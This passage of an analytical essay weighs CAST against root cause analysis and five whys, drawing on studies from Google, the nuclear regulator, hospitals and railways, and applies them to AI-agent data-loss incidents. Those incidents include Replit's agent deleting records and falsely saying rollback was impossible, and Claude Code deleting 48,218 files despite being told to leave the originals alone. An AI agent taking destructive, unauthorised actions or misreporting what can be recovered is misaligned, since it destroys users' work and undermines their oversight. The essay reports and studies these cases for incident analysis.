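The specialists would have had to check 16 states for a 90% chance of including an affected one, so a rule to sample at random would have helped little without a much larger sample. An automatic check of every name would work far better, and the original analysis had already recommended one. CAST explained this error well but pointed to a fix that was already on Google's list. The finding is more useful for other datasets, where people with the same belief could miss a local error that has nothing to do with names.

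CAST also covered the slow rollback. Engineers had believed that the dataset did not need a rollback. They were unsure how large the problem was, and it was unclear whether they or the import team were responsible for the decision. The original root causes don't cover the delay, since both concern how the wrong names got onto the map. Barroso also found that datasets had grown over time, which weakened the evaluation, the tool and the response to incidents.

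The original analysis covered organisational factors in this case, although Barroso's table comparing the two methods describes RCA's treatment of them as "technical only". A missing sampling rule is a gap in company policy, and four of the seven actions concern instructions, procedures or people. However, the analysis did not examine why the policy had seemed good enough.

Barroso also argues that analysts who build a chain of events can mistake sequence for cause. Even if the specialists had found the states with errors, Google's leaders might have overridden the failed evaluation and published the dataset anyway. This possibility is a good reason to check that an evaluation can block a release, but a weak objection to RCA. Nobody is known to have overridden anything in this incident, and Ladkin's counterfactual test changes as little as possible about what happened.

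The comparison has limits. Barroso has used Leveson's methods at Google for five years and gave the talk to demonstrate "the power of CAST". Whoever did the CAST analysis presumably had the original RCA to build on. A second RCA with the same advantage and the same extra time might also have found the import team's belief or the confusion over rollback. Barroso's slides don't show whether Google had fewer mapping errors afterwards.

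### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's trial

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried CAST with many more people, inviting over 60 of its staff to a series of seminars and workshops (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*). The invited staff included engineers, inspectors, researchers and managers, whose experience ranged from a summer job to more than 20 years.

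In the seminars, five randomly assigned groups analysed a fictional event built from real ones. In the workshops, groups of two to five people applied CAST to two real events. They could ask an expert facilitator about the method, and after each step the facilitator reviewed every group's results with all the groups. At the end, the groups compared their results with the official ones from plant operators' event reports and root cause analyses.

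Participants noted that the official results left out most of the CAST findings. The missing findings included the reasons behind unsafe actions, wrong assumptions by operators and engineers, gaps in the engineering methods that should have exposed those assumptions, and management factors. Groups of about four or more produced the most consistent results.

The trial is good evidence that people new to CAST can use it with help and can raise matters that official reports omit. It is much weaker evidence that CAST was the reason, because no group analysed the same events with another method under the same conditions. Engineers who had an expert on hand and knew they were looking for management factors might have added to the official reports with any method. The groups were also not working independently, because of the facilitator's reviews, so their consistency is weak evidence of what separate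 teams would find.

It is also unclear how many of the findings were established facts. The groups' results included both causes and questions that an investigation should ask. One participant wrote in the survey that the hard part was getting the information they were missing. A group working from written reports can suggest that an engineer held a wrong assumption, but it usually can't confirm this without an interview. The official investigators may have considered and rejected some of the same ideas.

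Everyone who answered the survey agreed that the commission would benefit from CAST and could do its job more effectively with it. They were answering yes-or-no questions, had made time for the sessions, and had not tried an alternative alongside CAST. One participant asked for a "blank slate" example of how CAST compares with current methods. Thomas and colleagues call the sessions exploratory, and they did not run that comparison. Thomas, the lead author, had also written the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson and was hardly neutral about the method.

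### Two comparisons from hospitals

*Application of CAST to hospital adverse events* (O'Neil, 2014) compares CAST with root cause analysis (RCA) on a realistic but fictionalised case that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had written to train its staff in RCA. The department had independently done an RCA of the case. O'Neil's CAST analysis identified a broader set of causes than the RCA and led to additional improvements.

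The independent RCA strengthens this design, because O'Neil could not have made the rival analysis look poor. But the RCA was written for training, so it only had to be good enough to teach the steps and may be thinner than a real investigation. The case is also fictionalised, so nobody can interview the staff, which makes it hard to check any cause that is not in the written account. O'Neil's work was a master's thesis supervised by Leveson.

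Canham, Jun and colleagues worked with a hospital trust in Leicester, England, to compare an RCA with a STAMP analysis of the same patient safety incident (*Integrating Systemic Accident Analysis into Patient Safety Incident Investigation Practices*). According to a summary by PSNet (2018), a US patient safety site, the STAMP analysis produced more system-level solutions, while the RCA's suggestions were mainly actions for individuals.

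This difference matters more than a longer list of causes would. Peerally and colleagues criticised hospital investigators for settling for training and reminders, as they did after the first wrong lens. If STAMP reliably led hospitals to redesign equipment or procedures instead, that would be a strong argument for it. One incident can't show that it does, and the hospital's RCA may have been a poor example of the method.

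### The Grayrigg derailment

The Swiss cheese model did better when researchers who were not promoting CAST made the comparison. On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and injuring 88 people, 30 of them seriously. The train had run over a faulty set of points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. The bars that held these rails in position had come loose or broken.

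A local track manager had volunteered to do a routine inspection five days earlier and combine it with a supervisory one, but forgot to check these points. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

Underwood and Waterson analysed the derailment with the Australian version of the Swiss cheese model, an Accimap and STAMP. They followed the steps of CAST for the STAMP analysis. Underwood did the Swiss cheese and STAMP analyses, and Waterson drew the Accimap. Both worked from the official investigation report. They then exchanged results and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

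| | Swiss cheese (Australian version) | Accimap | STAMP, using CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One chart of events, conditions and risk controls | One chart of decisions and their consequences | Several documents, including a control structure |
| Missing feedback to managers | Not on the chart | Not on the chart | A required part of the analysis |
| Time taken | About half as long as STAMP | About half as long as STAMP | About twice as long as either of the others |
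| Expected consistency between users, in the researchers' judgement | Moderate | Low | Moderate |

All three analyses went well beyond the forgotten inspection. The Swiss cheese chart contained few individual actions and many local conditions and weak risk controls. It linked much of the weakness to how Network Rail, the company in charge of the track, managed maintenance. This counts against the claim that people who use the Swiss cheese model stop looking for causes once they find an unsafe act.

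STAMP showed more clearly who controlled what and which information did not reach those controllers. For example, Underwood recorded that the signalling system could not detect the failed points. An analyst using the Swiss cheese model can look for missing feedback, but the chart has no set place for it, so a less careful analyst could easily leave it out.

Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains viable if people apply it through a detailed method such as the Australian one. They thought this method might suit working investigators, who need results quickly and have to explain them to others, while STAMP might suit researchers, who have more time and can accept a result that doesn't fit on one diagram.

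Applying the methods to a finished report limits what the comparison can show, because an analyst can rearrange the report's contents but can't uncover much that it leaves out. The official investigators had already examined Network Rail's managers and the regulator. Someone using the Swiss cheese model at the trackside, without a report, might not have looked that far. The report also lacked the information about government that a full Accimap needs, and it did not show whether years of reorganisation had made the railway less safe, which is a question in a full CAST.

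Underwood also did two of the analyses, so work on one could have influenced the other. The researchers left out the last step of CAST, which is to make recommendations, so the study can't show whether a Swiss cheese analysis and a CAST would have led Network Rail to make different changes.

### Whether two analysts agree

If a method's findings come from the incident and not from the person using it, two people who apply it separately should find much the same things. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), published in *Ergonomics*, describes the most careful test of this for CAST. It compares CAST with Accimap and with AcciNet, a newer method that starts from a network of the tasks people and machines perform.

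Thirty safety practitioners and researchers in Queensland, Australia, received training in all three methods and then used each to analyse a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They worked alone, with an hour for each method, and repeated the analyses four weeks later. The study team compared each person's two attempts, and also compared the second attempts of ten experienced participants with one another.

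They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For two analyses, let H be the number of choices that appear in both, F the number only in the first, M the number only in the second, and C the number of possible choices that both rejected. Then

MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. The researchers treated 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

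| Method | Same person, four weeks apart (30 people, mean) | Different people (10 people, median) |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Accimap | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Agreement between analysts was significantly higher for CAST than for the other two methods, but still only close to moderate. The median hit rate, H / (H + M), was 57% for CAST, so when one analyst made a choice, another typically made the same one a little over half the time. It was 42% for both of the other methods, and the researchers had set 80% as acceptable. Analysts were not very consistent with themselves either, whichever method they used.

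The task was also much easier than a real investigation. The researchers gave participants a list of causes, so they did not have to find any themselves. For CAST, participants also received a finished control structure with 14 controls and feedback channels. They matched each cause to one of these and then chose a type of failure for it. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structures. In a real CAST analysis, much of the disagreement would probably be about whom to include. Analysts could disagree, for example, about whether Anthropic belongs in the Replit diagram.

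The materials may also have given CAST an advantage. Its list contained 17 causes, compared with 37 for Accimap and 35 for AcciNet. The Accimap task also required participants to draw links between causes, and they agreed least on those links.

The statistical significance probably also overstates the evidence. The researchers compared each of the ten people's analyses with the other nine, which gives 90 comparisons for each method. But the coefficient is the same whichever analysis comes first, so only 45 of those comparisons are distinct, and all of them come from the same ten people. CAST's lead is large enough to take seriously, but the study needs repeating with more analysts and a different accident.

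*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014, killing 304 people. Two of the analyses used Accimap and two used STAMP, and the analysts had identified the causes themselves. According to the *Ergonomics* paper, the causes overlapped by 65% between the two STAMP analyses and by 38% between the two Accimap analyses. The overlap between methods was as low as 8%.

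That last figure suggests that the choice of method can affect the findings far more than the choice of analyst. Some of the gap may come from how the methods express findings, since one analyst might record "inadequate inspection" where another lists three separate decisions by inspectors. There were only two analyses for each method, so the 65% and the 38% each describe a single pair.

Two analysts can agree on a finding that is wrong. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2021, compared trained practitioners' results with those of experts, and the match was again weak to moderate for all three methods. That experiment could only test the results against expert opinion, because nobody has a complete and certain list of an accident's causes.

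The two experiments give some reason to prefer CAST to an Accimap when people work alone. Neither included five whys, ordinary RCA or a method based on the Swiss cheese model, so they give no direct evidence about the choice between CAST and the methods that most software companies use. Card's prediction that two teams using five whys would reach different results is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

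Some engineers now treat agreement between methods as evidence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system in which language models investigate software failures in autonomous heavy vehicles. Separate sessions use different RCA techniques, including five whys and a timeline with a causal graph, partly because a single agent tends to stop at the first explanation that fits. When several sessions arrive at the same mechanism, the system counts this as corroboration when it ranks the explanations.

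This is a sensible way to widen a search, but the sessions may not be independent. If they all run the same model, they can miss the same things whatever technique they use. Agreement between people from different organisations would usually be stronger evidence.

### Longer lists of causes and fewer accidents

The comparisons most favourable to CAST come from people close to it. Barroso practises it, Thomas co-wrote a handbook on its sister method, and Leveson supervised O'Neil. Underwood and Waterson, who knew all three of the methods they compared and had less at stake in the result, defended the older model. This doesn't prove bias, because people who know a method well also use it well. An expert's CAST may be better than a busy team's RCA for reasons that have little to do with either method.

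The order of the analyses can also favour CAST. In the Google and nuclear cases, an official analysis already existed when CAST was applied. The second analysts can start from an existing timeline and list of causes, and they know which weaknesses turned out to matter. To remove this advantage, researchers would have to give separate teams the same raw evidence without showing them each other's results.

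Extra time has a similar effect. Underwood needed about twice as long for STAMP as for the Swiss cheese analysis. A team that spent twice as long on five whys could have drawn both Replit chains and started a third on the false claim about rollback. Unless researchers give each method the same number of hours, they can't tell how much of the difference in findings comes from the method.

The most serious weakness of these studies is that they count or compare findings, and a longer list of causes is not necessarily better. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, reviewed 73 studies published between 1990 and July 2018. Of these, 43 used HFACS, 20 used Accimap, six used STAMP or CAST, and four used Hollnagel's method, which looks at how ordinary variations in work combine. Little published work had therefore used CAST,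 at least in academic journals.

Analysts in these studies found more causes near the bottom of the system than near the top, although the methods are meant to cover all of it. The Accimaps averaged 13.4 causes at the level of physical events and front-line actions, but only 3.2 at the level of government policy. This may be because more happens near the accident, or because the official reports that analysts rely on describe it in more detail. The totals don't show which causes matter, since one change to a regulation could prevent more accidents than a dozen changes to equipment.

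There is little evidence on whether any of these methods prevents accidents. PSNet's page on root cause analysis (RCA) cites a 2013 study in which Veterans Affairs facilities that did fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of harmful events than those that did more. That is encouraging for RCA, but it is only a correlation, and a well-run hospital may both investigate more and harm fewer patients. England's health service has since moved from RCA to systems-based approaches. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor and Berzins, 2026) compares recommendations made before and after the change, and notes that the effect of the change on learning and care is still unknown.

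*Unsafe at any AUC* recommends studying how such methods perform in organisations that use them for AI. Researchers could also run an experiment on agent incidents that would be very hard to run on a railway. Wang and colleagues have already rebuilt reported agent incidents so that anyone can rerun them with few resources. Researchers could give several teams the records of one incident and equal time, and have each team use a different method. They could then apply each team's recommendations to the rebuilt system and measure how often an agent still destroys the data, both in the original task and in variations the teams had not seen.

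This would replace a count of findings with a count of losses. It would also put CAST at a disadvantage, because researchers can test an approval step or a separate database within hours by rebuilding the incident, but not whether recovery documentation will still be accurate two years after a company names an owner for it.

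## Whether CAST costs too much for small incidents

Even if such an experiment favoured CAST, a company would still have to decide whether the losses CAST prevents are worth the extra hours. Underwood spent about twice as long on a STAMP analysis of the Grayrigg derailment as on a Swiss cheese analysis, and he had a finished report to work from. Most agent incidents do far less harm than a derailment, and a team can usually finish a five whys analysis in under an hour.

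### What investigators say about time

For *Systemic accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) interviewed 42 safety specialists from ten countries about why so few people outside universities used methods such as STAMP. About a quarter (26%) mentioned the time an analysis takes, including four of the nine full-time accident investigators (44%).

Several other complaints were more common. Of the 42, 45% mentioned the need to hold somebody accountable, 43% thought researchers did not design their methods for practitioners, and 38% wanted more proof that a method works. The study used a convenience sample, and most of the practitioners in it had never heard of STAMP. Their remarks therefore show how stretched investigators are, but they don't come from people who had tried CAST and found it slow.

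The remarks still deserve attention. One health and safety professional had trained in a more complex method but would use it only after "a major incident", and saw five whys as the starting point for an easy case. An accident investigator estimated that, because of funding, the team had a 14 in 15 chance of missing an investigation it ought to attend. A team in that position would carry out even fewer investigations with a method that takes twice as long.

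Besides time, an analyst needs training and information. Full-time investigators sometimes take a two-year university diploma, but a human factors specialist described a week-long course that had shrunk to a day and a half. Other companies may hold some of the information, such as a supplier's confidential documents, and some may have to come from senior managers. Underwood and Waterson cite Leveson herself as suggesting in 2004 that an analyst typically gets enough data for STAMP only from the long report that follows a large accident. For this reason, one researcher they interviewed expected to go back to simpler methods in industry.

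Small agent incidents rarely produce a long report. To write one, Lemkin would have needed Replit's logs and interviews with its engineers, which he could not have obtained however much time he spent. A CAST by a customer therefore takes fairly little time, because much of it consists of questions that nobody will answer. Replit could answer them, but most of the expense would be its engineers' time.

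One interviewee thought that different methods suit different situations, and that CAST made good sense for highly automated systems that depend on reliable software. An agent platform fits that description better than most of the workplaces in the study.

### Trials with beginners

Underwood later observed six trainee accident investigators as they took part in a realistic simulated investigation and then used STAMP to analyse the data they had collected. *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap* (Underwood, 2013) concluded that the method was not usable enough for practitioners, that its diagrams did not meet their needs, and that it would have difficulty gaining acceptance unless both improved. The journal version, *'Accident investigation in the wild'* (Underwood, Waterson and Braithwaite, 2015), also says that usability and graphics need improvement.

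Six trainees are a very small group. They also did this before Leveson published the *CAST Handbook* in 2019, so a similar group might do better today. Underwood still recommended systemic methods as one part of an investigator's toolkit.

Participants in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's trial were much more positive, but the trial also shows that learning CAST takes time and supervised practice. About a third of the participants could not attend every session because of other commitments, and some became confused about what they had missed. Thomas and colleagues found that reading and presentations gave people only limited familiarity with CAST, and that people needed practice under a qualified instructor. They also repeat the handbook's advice to use a team from several disciplines, because the larger groups had been more consistent. One participant expected that senior managers would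 first have to accept that the extra safety was "cost-justified".

A software company would face the same difficulties. Four engineers who are free for the same several days are hard to find, especially just after an incident, and few companies employ someone who can supervise a first CAST analysis.

### How many hours it takes

Published figures for how many hours a CAST analysis takes are hard to find. Wong and Pawlicki, in *Implementing CAST in Health Care*, put an ordinary hospital root cause analysis at 20 to 90 person-hours. If CAST takes twice as long, as it did for Underwood, it would need 40 to 180. This is a rough guess, because the ratio comes from one analyst's work on one derailment and compares CAST with a method other than root cause analysis.

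In a USENIX article, Google's engineers describe "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" as relatively little effort for STPA, but they give no figure for CAST. That was probably little effort for them, because they were analysing some of Google's most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to trouble. Several weeks of an engineer's time would not be a small effort for a company with ten engineers.

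### Replies from people who use CAST

Some people have used CAST on incidents that did little harm, such as the brief outage that Entropic Thoughts analysed. *A CAST Analysis of an Accident of Software Project* (2019) describes another, in Japan, where an online trading system went down while a team was moving a new version into production. No users suffered damage. In their first report, investigators blamed the subcontractor's staff, who had introduced a defect and failed to catch it.

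A senior manager worried that people on the project would lose the respect of their colleagues, and asked for a deeper analysis. A team from both companies used CAST and found that the working process had drifted from the one originally defined, which helped the defect to be introduced and to go undetected. The main contractor's process owner and manager therefore shared responsibility for missing it. The manager got the team to accept this conclusion, and the team said it preserved the trust between them.

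This is a good argument against judging an incident only by its damage. If the first report had stood, the subcontractor's staff might have become less willing to admit mistakes, and the next defect could have been harder to trace. But a manager didn't need a full CAST to ask why the process had changed. Unlike Lemkin and Replit, the two companies also worked on the analysis together, so neither lacked data that the other held.

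Google is the best-known software company to have adopted Leveson's methods. Its engineers used to manage reliability mainly with error budgets, which are agreed limits on how much a service may fail in a given period. They explain in the USENIX article that this works for a web page that sometimes loads slowly, but the budget has to be zero for losses such as deleted data or a privacy breach. A company whose agents can delete customers' data also needs a budget of zero for that loss.

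Google's page on STAMP says the company is "exploring" the model and using CAST to "supercharge our postmortems". Barroso writes that Google has used CAST successfully for three years to analyse "major incidents". This is evidence that software engineers can use the method regularly, but not that they should use it on small incidents. It suggests that Google keeps CAST for major incidents, as the health and safety professional kept the complex method for serious cases.

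### A break-even sum

A rough calculation with illustrative figures helps to show when CAST's extra hours are worth paying for. Suppose four people each spend one hour on five whys or 20 hours on a CAST, and each person's time costs $100 an hour. Five whys then costs $400 and CAST costs $8,000, a difference of $7,600.

Let L be the losses the company expects from similar incidents in future if it changes nothing. Let p₅ be the share of those losses that it would prevent after five whys, and p_C the share it would prevent after a CAST. CAST is worth its extra cost if

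(p_C − p₅) × L > $7,600.

| Future losses at stake (L) | Extra share that CAST must prevent |
|---|---|
| $8,000 | 95 percentage points |
| $20,000 | 38 |
| $50,000 | 15.2 |
| $200,000 | 3.8 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.76 |

If $8,000 is at stake, CAST could break even only by preventing nearly all of the losses when five whys would prevent almost none. One modest improvement that five whys missed would be enough if $200,000 were at stake. If five whys already prevents 60% of the losses, CAST can prevent at most the other 40%, so it can't break even unless at least $19,000 is at stake.

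Nobody has measured p_C − p₅, because the comparative studies counted findings rather than losses. The calculation is therefore most useful at the two ends of the table, where the answer barely depends on that difference. In the middle rows, a company would have to guess the difference.

Two other costs could change the result. One is carrying out recommendations, since CAST tends to produce more of them. If the additional ones cost $20,000, CAST would have to prevent an extra 13.8% of a $200,000 loss instead of 3.8%. The other is training. A week's course for four people would take 160 hours, or $16,000 at the same rate. That adds $8,000 to each analysis for a company that does two and $800 for one that does twenty, which is partly why CAST makes more sense at Google than at a start-up.

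L also depends on who calculates it. If a typical deletion by an agent costs a customer $2,000, a customer who expects four more has $8,000 at stake, while a platform whose customers will suffer a hundred has $200,000 at stake. The same incident can therefore be too small for the customer to study with CAST but large enough for the platform. The platform reaches the higher figure only if it treats its customers' losses as its own. Replit's figure would have been much lower if it had counted only the refunds it might owe.

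CAST also takes time away from simpler analyses. The 80 hours in this example would be enough for 20 five-whys meetings. A company that spent all its time on two or three thorough analyses would not have a collection of simple ones like the one HubSpot looked back on.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

It is often hard to tell how small an incident is. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a September 2026 Reddit post in which a developer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer was working on software for analysing historical stock-option prices. The post is no longer online.

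InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files elsewhere, here the developer's working files. While clearing out the old test environment, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

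It also destroyed most of the project's Git repository, the store of earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The agent then told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. Other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

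This developer learned of the loss immediately but seems to have had much less to restore from than Lemkin, who found out late and was able to restore the records.

A CAST would be a poor use of the developer's time. Five whys would very likely lead to setting up a remote backup, which takes perhaps an hour and would limit the damage from almost any future deletion, whatever caused it. Anthropic has more reason to do a CAST, because many people use Claude Code on Windows and some of them will have junctions in their projects. It could ask whether the scaffold checks where a deletion will actually take effect, and whether the listing that the model received distinguished junctions from folders. If the listing did not, the model could not have known from it that the files were live.

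### A television series that no agent deleted

A month later, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) attributes the claim to unnamed sources, who told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The loss came to hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), and the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

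The agent was probably never involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup and said the raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again. An investigation backed by a named executive is better evidence than anonymous sources, even though TV4 has a reputation to protect.

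Anyone who started a CAST from the first headline would have included an agent in the control structure and spent days on its permissions. Investigators should therefore spend a few hours establishing the basic facts before choosing a method. This applies to five whys too, but a wrong starting point wastes much more time in a long analysis.

The incident was large, and who or what deleted the finished edit hardly changes that. Mastiff would still benefit from asking why one mistake could remove the edit, who was responsible for the backup, and when someone last tested it, because an agent with access to the same server could cause the same loss.

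### Sorting by actual loss or by possible loss

Companies that can't investigate every incident thoroughly need a rule for choosing which ones to prioritize. The simplest is to rank incidents by the damage they did. Damage is fairly easy to estimate, and the rule is hard to argue with, but the amount of damage depends heavily on luck. The deletions in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, for example, would score zero only because the production tables happened to be temporary.

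A second rule sorts incidents by the damage they could plausibly have done. Paradies (2023), who sells a root cause method, advises companies to treat small incidents that might have been major accidents as seriously as actual major accidents. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) lists concerns from international regulators, who want operators to decide clearly which incidents to investigate and to include near misses.

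A 2021 incident at Google shows the value of looking at possible loss. An automatic system there reduces the computing resources reserved for services that seem not to need them. It received wrong figures for one critical service and scheduled a large cut. The system waited several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut caused a significant outage.

Suppose an engineer had noticed the pending cut by chance and cancelled it. Nothing would have been lost, and a company that sorted incidents by actual loss would have closed the matter in minutes. But the wrong figures and the missing notification would have remained, and they could have affected the next service. Google's engineers similarly explain in the USENIX article that a system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before any loss, which gives people longer to notice it.

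Four of the deletions look quite different under the two rules:

| Incident | Actual loss | A plausible worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary tables on production systems | None | The agents delete customers' records |
| Replit, July 2025 | Records that a rollback seems largely to have restored, and some of Lemkin's work | Lemkin believes the claim about rollback for a week, and the saved history expires |
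| 48,218 files, September 2026 | One developer's working files and their history | The junctions point to a company's shared files |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | The finished edit and a season's delay | The raw footage goes too, and there is no series |

Only the television series is clearly a large incident by actual loss. By possible loss, all four deserve a closer look.

The second rule has the same problem. Almost any mistake by an agent that can run commands could have been a disaster if enough facts had been different, so a company could end up classing every incident as major. It would then have too many cases to investigate, like the investigator who could attend only one in fifteen.

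One way to limit the rule is to change a single ordinary fact about the incident and estimate how likely that version is. For the temporary tables, that fact is what they contained. If there was a 2% chance that they held records worth $500,000, each such deletion carried an expected loss of $10,000, even though the actual loss was nothing. If the company's agents do this twenty times a year, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, and to justify its extra cost CAST needs to prevent a share of that loss only 3.8 percentage points larger than five whys would. The 2% is a guess, but writing it down lets somebody else challenge it.

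It also helps to ask what limited the damage, because an incident that ended well by luck should move up the list. A backup that a company tests regularly will probably work again. But if a user happened to try a rollback after reading that it was impossible, that was mostly luck, and the next customer might not try.

Another weakness of using possible loss is that a manager who doesn't want an investigation could understate it by choosing a mild version of what might have happened. Some of Underwood and Waterson's interviewees described similar pressure, including from a client who told a consultant how to use its analysis tools to avoid "black spots" on its safety record. Someone outside the team that had the incident should therefore make the estimate.

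### Adding a control structure to an ordinary post-mortem

A company can do something between an hour of five whys and a full CAST. The addition that takes the least work is a one-page control structure, limited to the people, organisations and software that could have prevented the loss. An engineer running ordinary services could follow the version on Red Hat's blog, which adapts CAST to reviews of service outages and suggests starting with a high-level diagram if none exists.

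In the Replit incident, Lemkin could have drawn such a page without Replit's help. Within minutes, it would have shown that nearly everything he knew about his data came from the agent he was trying to supervise, and the obvious response would have been to look at the database directly. The boxes for Replit's engineers and managers would have stayed almost empty, but empty boxes at least remind people to ask for the missing information.

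A team can also add a few questions from CAST to its usual meeting:

- What did each person, and the agent, have in front of them at the time?
- What did each of them take to be true, and how could they have found out otherwise?
- Who could have blocked the action, and what did they expect others to do?
- What had changed since people last thought the arrangement was safe?

In the 48,218-file case, the first question leads to what the agent's tools displayed for a junction. The third leads to the developer's instruction to leave the originals alone. Like Lemkin's freeze, that instruction was not enforced by anything.

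Suppose the diagram and the questions turn a one-hour meeting into a three-hour one. With four people at the same $100 an hour, the analysis costs $1,200, or $800 more than five whys. To recover that $800, it would have to prevent 10 percentage points more of an $8,000 loss than five whys does, compared with 95 for the full CAST. But it would find less than the full CAST, because three hours in a meeting room leave no time to interview a manager or check an old decision. The answers would be partly guesses by whoever attended.

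### Templates

Wong and Pawlicki tried to shorten CAST for radiotherapy departments, where staff have little time for training and most have no engineering background. They prepared a general list of five losses and five hazards, and a ready-made control structure with 39 controllers and roughly 100 control actions, divided into eight views. An investigator picks the relevant views and edits them.

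The example is a six-year-old with a tumour in the thigh. The staff planned the treatment without combining the available MRI images with the other scans, so the area marked for radiation was 30% larger than it needed to be, which raised the risk of stunted growth and infertility. The investigator used three of the eight views and adapted the treatment-planning view mostly by deleting boxes.

The questions come from templates too. The investigator fills in a sentence such as "How did the [controller] choose to perform [the action]?" to ask how the treatment planner chose whether to combine the images. One finding was that the planner did not know the images were needed, because the doctor's request had left them out. The proposed remedies included a request form that requires doctors to justify leaving out the MRI images, and a monthly audit of those justifications.

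Wong and Pawlicki expected a template diagram to make CAST quicker and easier for beginners, but they were then still planning a field test at a cancer centre in San Diego. Editing a diagram plausibly takes less time than drawing one. Somebody still has to build the original, though, and 39 controllers is a lot of work for a single hospital, so a template is worth building when many incidents can share it.

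Agent incidents probably share enough for a platform to reuse one template. The same few controllers keep appearing: a user, a model, a scaffold, the company that runs it, the company that stores the data, and the model's developer. A platform could draw them once, with the usual commands and feedback, and delete whatever doesn't apply to a given incident. But people may then stop looking for anything the template lacks. If Replit left Anthropic out of its template, every later analysis would probably leave out the model's training too.

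A language model could draft the diagram and the questions from a company's documents. This would save some writing time, but much less of the work of finding out what people believed and why, which takes the most effort. A fluent draft could make matters worse if the team mistook plausible guesses about its managers for findings. The agent's part in the incident is easier to examine because engineers can rerun the agent.

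### One CAST for several incidents

A company can also do one CAST for a group of similar incidents. According to the Energy Institute's guidance, regulators want lessons analysed by theme across an industry. Peerally and colleagues recommended something similar for hospitals.

Two incidents reported by Tom's Hardware, in which agents deleted users' files, would fit into such a group. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the immediate cause was a clash between variables, and an automatic safety measure that had switched the agent to an older model may have contributed.

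In all three incidents, the agent deleted files outside the location it was supposed to clear. Three separate five-whys meetings might produce three narrow fixes, one for junctions, one for home directories and one for variable names. An investigator looking at the incidents together would be more likely to ask why nothing checked the final location before a large deletion, and who at Anthropic receives such reports. The third incident also raises the question of whether anyone had considered how changing the model affects a task already under way.

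Analyzing several incidents in one CAST also makes its cost easier to justify. Suppose a company holds a five-whys meeting after each of ten incidents, then spends 120 hours on a single CAST of all ten. The CAST adds $12,000, or $1,200 per incident. With $8,000 at stake in each incident, the CAST breaks even if it prevents 15 percentage points more of the losses than the five-whys meetings alone.

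Grouping incidents has drawbacks. Incidents with the same outcome can have different causes, so a team that groups everything called "deleted files" may force them into one explanation. A deletion caused by the scaffold dropping the user's instruction needs a different remedy from one caused by a misread junction. Waiting for enough incidents also leaves the hazard in place, so the company should make the obvious repairs after each one. A customer who has had one deletion has nothing to group it with. Only the platform, the model's developer or an insurer sees enough deletions, and it would have to collect the logs before anyone deletes them.
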